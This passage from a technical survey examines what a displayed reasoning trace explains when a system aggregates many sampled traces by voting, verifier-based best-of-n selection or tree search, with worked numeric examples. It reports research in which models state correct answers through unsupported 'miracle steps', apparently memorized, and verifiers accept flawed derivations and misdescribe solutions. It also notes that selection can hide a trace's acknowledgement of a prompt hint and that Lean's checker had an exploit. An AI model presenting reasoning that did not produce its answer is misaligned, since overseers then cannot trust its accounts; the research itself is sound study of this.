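When the builder is liable, a trace reaches that answer only if it gets both premises right, which happens 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Most traces therefore tend to answer "not liable" whatever the facts are. When the builder is not liable, a trace can get a premise wrong and still give the right answer. The chance of being right for the right reasons is 69% for premise voting and 32% for answer voting in every row.

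Which procedure is right more often depends on how often the premises are true. If each is true in half of all cases, independently of the other, premise voting is right 84% of the time and answer voting 81%. If each is true in only 30% of cases, answer voting is right 92% of the time and premise voting 90%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that answer voting generally does better when voters are few, when they are not very competent and when the premises are seldom true.

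Here, List doubts that a single accuracy figure is a good measure. A medical test that always comes back negative is almost always right about a rare disease, but it is useless. Answer voting can behave similarly. If p is between 0.5 and about 0.71 (the square root of one half), adding voters moves the chance that answer voting recognizes a liable builder toward zero and the chance that premise voting does so toward 1.

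List also describes cases in which answer voting is clearly better. Suppose a board of experts must decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. If a component is faulty, each expert has a better than even chance of noticing that something is wrong, but a less than even chance of naming the right component. A large board that votes on each component will probably find none faulty and wrongly declare the shuttle safe, while a direct vote on safety will probably give the right answer. Traces that review a computer program could follow the same pattern, with most reporting a bug but placing it in different functions. The majority answer that there is a bug would then be correct, but the displayed trace might well point to the wrong function.

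The results in favor of premise voting assume that a voter's judgments on the two premises are independent. List (2002) notes in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that strong dependence between these judgments makes the conflict much rarer. Traces probably violate the independence assumption to some degree, because a model uses what it has already written about the contract when it discusses the breach.

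### When the conflict arises and when it cannot

List also calculated how likely the conflict is. His model assumes that all voters have the same probabilities of holding each set of judgments and judge independently. This is an idealization for judges, but it fits traces well when a developer samples them separately from one model with the same prompt and settings.

One of his scenarios is close to the nine-trace example. Each voter has a 33% chance each of accepting both premises, only the first, or only the second, and a 1% chance of accepting neither. The probability of a conflict is 22% with three voters, 62% with 11, 91% with 31 and 99.9% with 101. Sampling more traces would likewise make the conflict nearly certain, because the model's underlying probabilities already conflict.

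Small differences in the probabilities can reverse this trend. If each voter has a 49% chance of accepting both premises, a 20% chance of accepting only the first, and a 20% chance of accepting only the second, the probability of a conflict among 1,001 voters is 74%. If the chance of accepting both is 51% instead, the probability of a conflict is 26% and falls toward zero as the group grows. These figures follow from assumed probabilities, so they don't show how often real batches of traces conflict.

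The conflict cannot arise if more than half of the traces accept all the premises. With two premises, this is guaranteed when more than three quarters of the traces accept each one, because more than half must then accept both.

List and Pettit describe another safe case, called unidimensional alignment. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every claim, so a system that displayed the middle trace would show reasons that match the majority view. The nine traces do not fit this pattern. If the contract's supporters are on the left and the breach's supporters are on the right, the three traces for "liable" are in the middle, with opponents on both sides.

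Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves that majority voting on every claim is guaranteed to be consistent exactly when the rules connecting the claims can be broken down into rules that each involve at most two claims. The rule "if the builder is liable, there was a breach" involves two. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so if one majority accepted "liable" and another accepted "no breach", some voter would have accepted both and broken the rule. "If there was a valid contract and a breach, the builder is liable" involves three claims, and three majorities need not have any voter in common. Majority voting is therefore consistent on a chain of reasoning in which each step uses only one earlier claim, but a single step that combines two claims can be enough to produce a conflict.

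### Traces do not share a list of premises

In court, the law requires judges to decide particular issues, but a model writing freely has no such list. In one trace, the model may conclude that the contract is invalid and stop there, without considering the breach. In another, it may start from a similar case that the builder won and infer that there can't have been a breach. List and Pettit observe that people also differ over which claims are premises and which are conclusions, and that the claims themselves don't settle this.

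Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the result of a premise vote can also depend on whether the vote is on broad premises or on the narrower claims behind them. Suppose that, of the six traces that accept a breach, three do so because the builder finished late and three because the roof leaks. A vote on "there was a breach" passes 6 to 3, and the builder is liable. If the system takes separate votes on lateness and on the leak, each claim fails 3 to 6, and the builder is not liable.

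In *Rationale Belief Aggregation for Self-Verified Reasoning*, a Stanford course project, Shrivastava ran into this problem in practice when using a model to split traces into separate beliefs. Some beliefs were too small to be useful, such as that black and white are two colors, for a question about whether the Asian black bear is multicolored. Others combined several claims, such as that the Wachowskis directed *The Matrix* and are both transgender women.

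### Attempts to count the reasoning

Several methods use the content of the traces to choose an answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combines reasoning from the traces in a weighted graph, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two earlier methods vote on beliefs or weight votes by meaning.

Shrivastava tested two ways of using beliefs with an early GPT-3 model and ten traces per question. In belief aggregation, the model extracts beliefs from the traces, and a program scores each belief by how likely the model is to state it in answer to the question. The program then selects the highest-scoring set of beliefs that don't contradict each other, and the model answers again with that set in its prompt. In belief majority voting, the model answers the question once with each belief in its prompt, and the final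 answer is the most common one.

Neither method beat an ordinary vote on 200 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The ordinary vote scored 70.6% and the best version of each belief method scored 69.5%, a difference of about two questions. Belief aggregation did give a definite answer to 3% to 4% more questions, partly because it could still answer when the traces were evenly split. It also did slightly better than the ordinary vote on two other sets of questions.

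Belief majority voting counts the answers that the beliefs lead to, not how many traces accept each belief, so despite its name it is not a premise-based procedure. Also, a belief such as "there was a valid contract" alone does not settle whether the builder is liable, so the model has to supply the other premise each time.

In *Semantic Self-Consistency*, Knappe, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the vote on final answers but weighted the traces. Their method turns each trace into an embedding and adds up its cosine similarities to every trace in the batch. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The sum is the trace's weight, and the answer with the highest total weight wins. Unlike in a plain vote, the wording of the reasoning can change the result.

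Across five models, this raised accuracy over a plain vote by an average of 3.1 points on AQuA-RAT (algebra problems), 1.0 point on SVAMP (simpler word problems) and 5.5 points on StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 7B gained 13.5 points, but Mistral 7B lost 2.6. GPT-4o mini, which had the highest plain-vote accuracy on all three sets, gained between 0.5 and 3.1 points. Knappe and colleagues also tried weighting each trace by how close its embedding was to the average. That method did worse than a plain vote in six of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

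Weighting by similarity would not resolve the conflict among the nine traces. Suppose traces with the same judgments have similarity 1, traces accepting both premises have similarity s to all the others, and contract-only and breach-only traces have similarity t to each other. The total weight is then 9 + 18s for "liable" and 18 + 18s + 18t for "not liable". "Not liable" wins unless t is −0.5 or lower, which is unlikely for two texts about the same dispute. The embeddings measure the traces' overall similarity, and two traces can be very similar while disagreeing about whether there was a breach.

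## What a verifier's pick explains in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling returns the trace that a verifier scores highest. The returned answer comes from that trace, so it explains more than a trace taken from a winning majority. It still doesn't explain why the system chose it over the others.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

The developer samples n traces, y_1 to y_n, and the verifier v gives each one a number. The system returns

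y* = arg max_i v(y_i)

Suppose that a system samples four traces and the verifier scores them from 0 to 1.

| Trace | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.81 |
| 2 | A | 0.64 |
| 3 | B | 0.90 |
| 4 | C | 0.40 |

Best-of-n returns trace 3 and its answer B, although a majority vote would return A.

An outcome verifier judges whether the final result is right. It can be a program that runs code against tests, or a language model trained on solutions labeled only by whether their final answers were correct. Such a model reads the reasoning, but only to judge whether the answer is correct. A process verifier scores every step, and the developer combines the step scores into one, for example by taking the lowest. In the library problem, two of the 11 traces that reached 72 did so through errors that cancel out. An outcome verifier that is given only the 72 must score them the same as the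 other nine, while a process verifier can penalize the step "a quarter of 96 is 14".

Process verifiers often learn from final answers too. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to produce their training labels without human graders. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. A step that wrongly calculates a quarter of 96 as 14 can therefore get a high label if the model usually notices and corrects the error.

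### Why the system returned this trace

The system returned B because it returned trace 3, which ends in B. The trace question is whether the steps in trace 3 led the model to B, and researchers can test this as they would for any single trace. The answer to the system question is that the verifier gave trace 3 a score of 0.90, higher than the other traces' scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.40. None of these scores appears in trace 3, because the model finished writing it before the verifier scored it.

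The top trace passes the but-for test more easily in best-of-n sampling than in a majority vote. Without trace 3, the system would have returned trace 1 and its answer, A. If the two highest-scored traces had shared an answer, deleting the top one would have changed the displayed reasoning but not the answer. If the verifier scores each trace separately, deleting a lower-scored trace never changes the result.

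A distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) applies here. Suppose a school admits only children who pass a third-grade reading test to a room. The test explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, which depends on how that child learned to read. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains the makeup of a population but not why an individual has its traits.

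Suppose the displayed trace checks its arithmetic twice. If the verifier gives high scores to traces that do this, it may explain why the system displays such a trace. The model, the prompt and the random draws that generated this trace explain why it checks its arithmetic. A reader who sees only careful traces may conclude that the model is careful, even if the verifier rejected 15 careless traces for each one displayed.

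In *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988), Karen Neander made the main objection to Sober's view. She argued that selection is cumulative, so it affects which variants can arise later. A complex eye requires many small changes, and the later ones are far more likely to occur in the right combination once selection has spread the earlier ones. Selection therefore helps explain why later individuals have eyes at all.

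The objection does not apply to a single round of best-of-n, because the model writes all n traces without information about their scores. It does apply when scores influence what the model writes next, as in a step-by-step search guided by a verifier. It also applies to training. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that developers train many reasoning models on solutions that a verifier has accepted. That selection partly explains how such a model writes, even in a trace that no verifier has scored.

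### How untypical the displayed trace is

When a verifier picks the best of 16 traces, its pick is on average at about the 94th percentile of everything the model might write, by the verifier's ranking, and has an 81% chance of being in the top tenth. The method is meant to select unusually high-scoring traces, so the displayed trace is a poor guide to how the model usually reasons.

Suppose 1% of a model's traces use a dubious shortcut and the verifier scores those traces above all others. The displayed trace then uses the shortcut whenever at least one of the 16 sampled traces does, which happens 15% of the time. Selection can also hide a common feature. If half of the traces acknowledge a hint in the prompt and the verifier ranks them below the rest, the displayed trace acknowledges the hint only when all 16 do, which happens about once in 65,000 questions.

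A standard bound limits the overall size of this effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, it compares the probability that best-of-n returns a given trace with the probability that the model writes that trace in a single attempt. It is the average, over returned traces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and it satisfies

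divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

If no two traces ever tie, the percentile u of a single random trace is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n traces has percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), since any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. Averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) over this density gives a divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties can only lower the divergence, and it is zero if the verifier gives every trace the same score and the system picks at random.

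Using natural logarithms, the bound for n = 16 is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. A typical returned trace (by geometric mean) is therefore at most about 6.3 times as likely under best-of-16 as in a single attempt. For n = 256, the bound is 4.55 nats, or a factor of about 95.

No trace, and no type of trace, can be more than n times as likely under best-of-n as in a single sample. So best-of-16 will hardly ever return reasoning that the model writes once in a million attempts, however highly the verifier would score it. The bound holds for any verifier, good or bad, so it doesn't show whether the selected traces are better. It also allows large distortions in a particular feature, as in the hint example.

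### Weighted voting

Weighted voting combines a verifier with a vote. Each trace votes for its own answer, and its vote counts in proportion to its score:

â = arg max_a Σ_i v(y_i) · 1(a_i = a)

In the example, A gets 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45, B gets 0.90 and C gets 0.40. The weighted vote returns A, but best-of-n returned B from the same traces and scores.

Suppose the system displays trace 1, the higher-scored of the two traces for A. If the developer deletes trace 2, which the reader never sees, the total for A falls to 0.81 and the system returns B. Trace 2 is therefore a but-for cause of the answer, just as trace 1 is, but the reader can't learn this from the text of trace 1.

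Depending on how scores are scaled, a trace for a losing answer can determine which answer wins. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a verifier that sometimes gave negative scores, so they rescaled the scores in each batch to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Rescaling the four traces' scores this way gives A a total of 1.30 and B a total of 1.00, so A still wins. But if the developer deletes trace 4, whose answer is C, the lowest remaining score is the 0.64 of trace 2, which becomes 0. A's total then falls to 0.65, and B wins with 1.00.

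Wu and colleagues proved that a majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer as the number of traces grows. They also proved that a weighted vote settles on the answer with the largest product of its probability under the model and the average score of the traces that end in it. In the library problem, where the model gives 72 with probability 55% and 62 with probability 30%, 62 would win only if its traces scored on average more than 1.83 times as high as those for 72. A good short explanation of a large weighted vote therefore has to mention both the verifier's scores and the model's probabilities.

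Best-of-n selects the trace with the highest score rather than averaging scores, so a larger batch gives the verifier more chances to overrate a bad trace. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a related problem in searches that use a verifier to choose which partial solutions to continue. These searches did better than plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind as the number of samples grew, because the verifiers misranked candidates.

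Some newer systems score each answer relative to the whole batch. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) uses a small ranking model to score each candidate answer on five features, including its number of votes relative to the leading answer and how often traces with the same answer pass through similar intermediate stages. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the method was more accurate with 18 traces from Llama 3.1 8B than a majority vote was with 99. In such a system, adding one trace can change the scores of several answers, so one trace alone can't explain any answer's score.

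### Correct answers with flawed derivations

Wang, Yang and colleagues had people grade the solutions that verifiers selected, to test whether the highest-scored trace is likely to have sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. They counted a solution as a false positive if its final answer was right but its derivation skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. Graders could overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer, and they accepted solutions in which the model had corrected its own mistake.

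In one selected solution, the model correctly gave the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3, even though it calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847. Another solution listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them before stating the correct answer, 245. A reader would learn almost nothing from that trace about where 245 came from.

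The experiment covered general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The problems came from MATH, the AIME (an American competition for strong high-school students) and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The researchers drew up to 256 samples per problem and used an outcome verifier with 72 billion parameters to select one by best-of-n or weighted voting.

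Accuracy rose with the number of samples, whether or not an answer also needed reasoning that the graders judged correct. But the gap between the two measures persisted at every sample size, so drawing more samples did not eliminate false positives. These were more common on harder problems. On the AIME problems, the Llama models had higher false-positive rates than the Qwen models, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher rate than the smallest Qwen.

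With 256 samples on 90 AIME problems, best-of-n gave the right answer on 25 problems (27.8%) for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, but 4 of those solutions (16.0%) were false positives, leaving 21 with acceptable derivations. For a related small model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers, it gave the right answer on 27 problems (30.0%), but 7 of those solutions (25.9%) were false positives, leaving 20. The second model thus had two more right answers but one fewer acceptable derivation, though differences this small could easily be due to chance.

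Tree search still returned correct answers with flawed derivations when a process verifier guided the reasoning step by step. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested two kinds on 100 MATH problems, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B: diverse verifier tree search, which explores several separate subtrees, and Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against little-explored ones. With both, the gap between the two accuracy measures again persisted as the number of samples grew.

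A better verifier would help less than one might expect from pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right answer. Many researchers treat pass@N as the upper limit for any selection method. On the AIME problems, it was far above best-of-n when only the answer counted, but the gap was much smaller when the derivation also had to be acceptable. So for many of the problems that best-of-n missed but pass@N counted as solved, the samples included a right answer but no sound solution for a verifier to find.

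### Results for reasoning models

Wang, Yang and colleagues ran only one small test on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with a weighted vote over 64 traces. The graders checked the solutions that the model wrote for the user, not its private traces. Many of the solutions were hard to check because they left out critical details. Of 69 solutions with correct answers, two contained errors even though the model had derived the answer correctly in its private trace.

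Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model using rewards for correct answers only. With 1,024 samples per problem, it reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems, but with valid reasoning on only 26.7%. They then gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions on which every correct answer from the 4-billion-parameter model had a flawed derivation.

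| Model | Correct answers | With flawed derivations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that invite unsound solutions. But models able to answer most of the questions still reached some of the answers by invalid reasoning.

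The "miracle steps" in the title are jumps to a correct result that the preceding steps don't support. Mang and colleagues had the small model answer without reasoning and checked whether the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses. It was for 83% of the problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where it had made other kinds of error. They think the model probably memorized some of the answers during training. If so, the displayed steps are both unsound and unfaithful, since the answer did not come from them. A verifier that rewards correct answers will select such a trace as readily as a genuine derivation.

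### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Stroebl and colleagues explain why more samples can't compensate for a verifier's mistakes. They consider a system that samples until the verifier accepts a result. Let r be the probability that a single attempt is correct, c the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability c·r, and both incorrect and accepted with probability f·(1 − r). So

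P(correct | accepted) = c·r / (c·r + f·(1 − r))

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier eventually accepts a result, but not that the accepted result is correct. Accuracy on the question therefore has a ceiling below 100% unless f is zero. The same ceiling applies to best-of-n if the verifier only passes or fails each trace and the system picks at random among those that pass. With graded scores, the ceiling is the share of correct traces among those that score highest.

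The paper's experiments used programming problems. A limited set of tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set determined which programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer, and it passed the limited tests because they contained only integers. Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. Some of the weaker models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

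The researchers summarized the results for Llama 3.1 8B in a simple model where a problem is easy with probability 0.58 and hard with probability 0.42. A single attempt is correct 87% of the time on an easy problem and 13% on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The formula gives a ceiling of 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones, or about 72% overall, compared with 56% for a single attempt.

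The number of rejected attempts also matters. In the same figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third, because each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. If an incorrect program does the developer as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to give up after two attempts. A reader deciding whether to trust a program would want to know how many attempts came before it, but the trace that produced it doesn't include that number.

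### Can a verifier filter out unsound traces?

The formula also applies to sound reasoning. Now let r be the share of sound traces among those that end in the right answer, c the probability that the verifier accepts a sound one, and f the probability that it accepts an unsound one. A verifier that checks only the answer accepts both kinds at the same rate, so c equals f and the formula reduces to r. In the library problem, nine of the 11 traces that reached 72 are sound, so 18% of the traces that pass an answer check will be unsound. That share stays the same even if the answer key is perfect and the developer draws a million traces in the same proportions.

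A verifier can do better only if it accepts sound traces more often than unsound ones that reach the same answer. Sun and colleagues measured this with 1,001 math solutions that had correct answers but deliberately flawed reasoning. Some had shuffled steps or lacked an essential step. Others used circular reasoning or relied on facts that the researchers had deleted from the question.

The best process verifier in the test, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions when the answer was wrong, but only 67.8% when the answer was right. It caught 91% of circular arguments and 49% of solutions with a missing step. It also accepted only 79.3% of valid solutions. If these rates held for the library problem, the share of unsound traces among the accepted ones would fall from 18% to about 8%. Drawing more traces would not reduce that share further. When the verifier missed a flaw, its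 lowest step score typically stayed above 0.8, much as it did for valid solutions, so a stricter threshold would not separate the missed flawed solutions from the valid ones well.

Large reasoning models had the same weakness when they graded the solutions. Claude Fable 5 did best but gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, and GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4%. Each of the nine models Sun and colleagues tested could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. A comparison group of 195 people, who graded solutions only to easier problems, missed about a quarter of the flaws.

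In an experiment on four open-weight models, the answer itself influenced these verdicts. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced the model's internal representation of the correct final answer with that of a wrong one, leaving the reasoning as it was. This reversed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. A high score for a trace may therefore mainly mean that the verifier agrees with the answer.

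Some verifiers write out their reasons, and a system could display these beside the trace to explain the choice. But these reasons are also a trace, and they can misdescribe the solution. In one test problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gave 40 miles as the distance remaining after the first stop, then gave 25 miles as the distance between the stops without showing the subtraction. DeepSeek R1 identified the gap but wrote that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally", and it accepted the solution. Many teachers would also forgive such a small omission, and the human graders did little better than chance on missing steps, but the model justified its verdict with a calculation that the solution did not contain.

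## What the final path of a tree search leaves out

In best-of-n sampling, the verifier scores only finished traces, while in tree search it scores unfinished reasoning, and those scores determine what the model writes next. The system then returns one path through the tree, from the question to an answer. That path looks like an ordinary trace, even if most of the text the model wrote is on other branches.

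### Beam search and Tree of Thoughts

The simplest tree search is beam search over steps. The model writes P candidate first steps, and the system keeps the B with the highest verifier scores. The model then writes P next steps for each, and the system again keeps the best B, repeating until all the surviving traces have reached an answer. The system returns the trace with the highest score. If P is 4, B is 2 and each trace has five steps, the model writes 36 steps and the reader sees five of them.

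Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used GPT-4 to both write and verify reasoning steps. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Each node of the tree holds the numbers that remain. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might write 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Under a separate prompt, the model then judges three times whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The system keeps the five best candidates at each of three steps.

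Tree search solved 74% of 100 hard Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 4% for ordinary single traces and 9% for a majority vote over 100 traces. About 60% of the ordinary traces had already failed after their first equation. For example, if the starting numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, a trace that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24.

The verifier prompt calls for a brief look-ahead. Given 5, 5 and 14, the model can compute 5 + 5 + 14 = 24 and answer "sure". The system then keeps that branch because the model has already solved the problem in a separate call, but the final path does not include that call's text.

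Yao and colleagues also describe a depth-first version. The model follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer. If the verifier's score falls below a threshold first, the system returns to the previous step and tries another branch.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a step it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and can return to a neglected branch later. It repeats four operations:

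1. Selection: starting from the question, the system moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each node, until it reaches a node that it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion: the model writes several possible next steps from that node.
3. Evaluation: the system estimates how promising the new steps are. Programs for games traditionally did this by playing random moves to the end, while systems for language models often use a verifier.
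4. Backup, or backpropagation: the system passes the estimate up the tree and updates every node on the way to the question.

Wu and colleagues give a standard formula for selection. At each node, the system chooses the branch s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = Q(s) + C · √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

Here, Q(s) is the average value of the trials that passed through s, N(s) is the number of those trials, and N(parent) is the number that passed through the node above. The second part, the exploration term, is large for branches with few trials, and the constant C sets its weight. Without this term, a branch whose first trial went badly might never get another.

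After a trial with value V, the backup adds 1 to N for each node on the path and recalculates its average, using the new N:

Q ← ((N − 1) · Q + V) / N

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two ways to turn a finished search tree into an output. The system can choose the next step by the number of visits to each branch, or it can use a complete path the search has found. Choosing by visit count is more cautious than choosing by average score, because a high average over two or three trials may be luck.

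### A choice between two steps

Suppose that a search has two possible first steps, X and Y, and has run 16 trials. Each trial continued to a complete solution, which the verifier scored between 0 and 1. With C = 0.4, the selection formula gives:

| Step | Trials | Average value | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 0.62 | 0.192 | 0.812 |
| Y | 4 | 0.48 | 0.333 | 0.813 |

The next trial would go to Y, despite its lower average, because the search has tried it less. If that trial scored 0.30, Y's average would fall to 0.444 and the following trial would go to X. If it scored 0.98, Y's average would rise to 0.58 and Y would get the following trial too.

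If the search stops after 16 trials, X has the most visits and the highest average value, so the returned path passes through X. That choice rests on 12 trials, and the reader sees at most one of them. Removing any one of the 12 scores from the average would leave X ahead, since even if the removed score were a perfect 1, the other 11 would average 0.585. In that narrow sense, no single trial, including the one displayed, is a but-for cause of the choice.

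Unlike votes, trials in a search also affect each other. If the first trial through X had scored close to zero, the formula might have sent many later trials to Y. To find out how much one trial mattered, a researcher would have to change its score and rerun the search from that point.

The path also doesn't show how easily the choice could have changed. One more trial could not have lifted Y's average above X's, but two more perfect trials would have raised it to 0.65. With a slightly larger budget, the system might have started its solution differently.

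### What is missing from the path

Most obviously, the final path leaves out the rejected material. In the example, this is Y with its four solutions and the other 11 solutions that began with X, some of which may have ended in different answers. Wu and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search often generates dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods. A significant portion of its paths only help the system estimate and select nodes.

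A tree search can discard look-ahead text even when that text determined which step it chose. In the diverse verifier tree search that Wang, Yang and colleagues tested, the model continues each candidate step for several further steps, always choosing the most likely token. The verifier takes this continuation into account when it scores the candidate, but the system adds only the candidate to the path, and the model may then continue differently. The discarded continuation might have contained the reason the step was a good idea.

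The path also lacks the verifier's judgments, which sometimes have no written form. *ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) scores steps with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained to distinguish step-by-step reasoning from direct answers. The classifier produces only a score, with no reasons that a system could display.

ThoughtProbe also uses more than one path to choose its answer, taking a weighted vote over all its branches. With Mistral-7B, it solved 38.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 17.1% for a majority vote.

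Some searches end in a vote, but the verifier has already influenced how many votes each line of reasoning gets. Wu and colleagues designed such a search, REBASE, which divides a fixed number of continuations among the steps at each depth. It sets the shares by applying softmax, the formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities, to the verifier's scores.

If the verifier scored X at 0.62 and Y at 0.48, the system would use the researchers' temperature of 0.1 to give X 13 of 16 continuations and Y the other 3, even if the model had been equally likely to write either step. A large margin in the final vote may therefore reflect the verifier's higher early score for X more than the model's distribution over answers.

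A weighted vote over 32 REBASE solutions from Llemma-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 46.8% on MATH-500, while the same vote over 256 independent samples scored 45.5%.

### Search inside a single trace

Reasoning models also try out alternatives within one trace, without a separate search program. In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for steps in such traces that could have run in parallel, and divided them into subtasks, which are all needed for the answer, and trials, which are competing attempts. On 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up 50.6% to 76.1% of these steps across nine models. The researchers had only summaries of the commercial models' traces.

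One of their examples is a Game of 24 with the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10. DeepSeek R1 tries 10 × (9 − 6) − 9, which is 21, and 9 × (10 − 6) − 9, which is 27. It later finds that 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24. The failed attempts stay in the text that the model reads as it continues, so they can influence what it writes next. A reader can see them in the full trace, but not if the system shows only a summary with the successful equation. The final path of a tree search leaves out the same kind of information.

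### Justifying a theorem and explaining a discovery

A path can justify its answer without explaining why the search found it. Anyone can check that (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the result does not depend on how many other equations the model tried. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this as the difference between the context of justification and the context of discovery. The difference is especially clear in mathematical proofs, because a computer can check the justification.

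*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. Each node of AlphaProof's search tree is a partial proof, with the facts established so far and the goals that remain. Each branch is a tactic, a command that advances the proof by one step. A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. Lean runs each tactic, and the system discards the invalid ones.

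AlphaProof selects the tactic a, at the state s, with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Here, Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, N counts visits, and c(s) sets the weight of exploration. The formula adds π(a | s), the probability the network gives the tactic, and the temperature τ controls how much influence that probability has. The search therefore tends to try the network's most probable tactics early.

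The backup rule changes when a tactic splits a goal into parts. To prove "P and Q", the system must prove both. An average would be misleading, because an easy proof of P is useless if the system can't prove Q. AlphaProof instead backs up the value of the part that seems to need the longest proof, and concentrates the search on that part. The finished proof contains both branches, so it is a small tree.

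AlphaProof stops when it finds a complete proof or disproof, or when its budget runs out. If it finds one, Lean checks the whole proof again from the original statement, and a further check confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Neither check uses the discarded branches, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came before it.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a separate language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them. It then spent two to three days on each problem it solved, training on variants of that problem.

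The published proofs don't include the refuted candidates or the variants, and don't need to, but someone who wants to know how AlphaProof found a proof would need both. Even a complete record of the last search tree would not be enough, because the training had already changed the network that guided the search.

A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, relies even more on judgments that don't appear in the final proof. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), it maintains a population of unfinished proofs that language models revise. Lean can't determine which unfinished proof is closest to success, so another language model ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system works more often on the higher-ranked ones. A bad ranking can waste computation, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Nexus resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician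 Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match the original question. A valid proof of a mistranslated problem does not solve the original. Experts translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and DeepMind's automatic translator got only 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems right on the first attempt. The guarantee also depends on the core of Lean's checker working correctly, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) mentions an exploit that has since been fixed.

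Most subjects have no such checker. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) calls acceptance by a reliable evaluator a strong warrant, but notes that only some fields, such as formal proof and code, have such evaluators. An argument that a builder is liable under a contract has to persuade its reader step by step, and a search does not make it sound. Even in mathematics, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that tree search can return right answers with flawed derivations.

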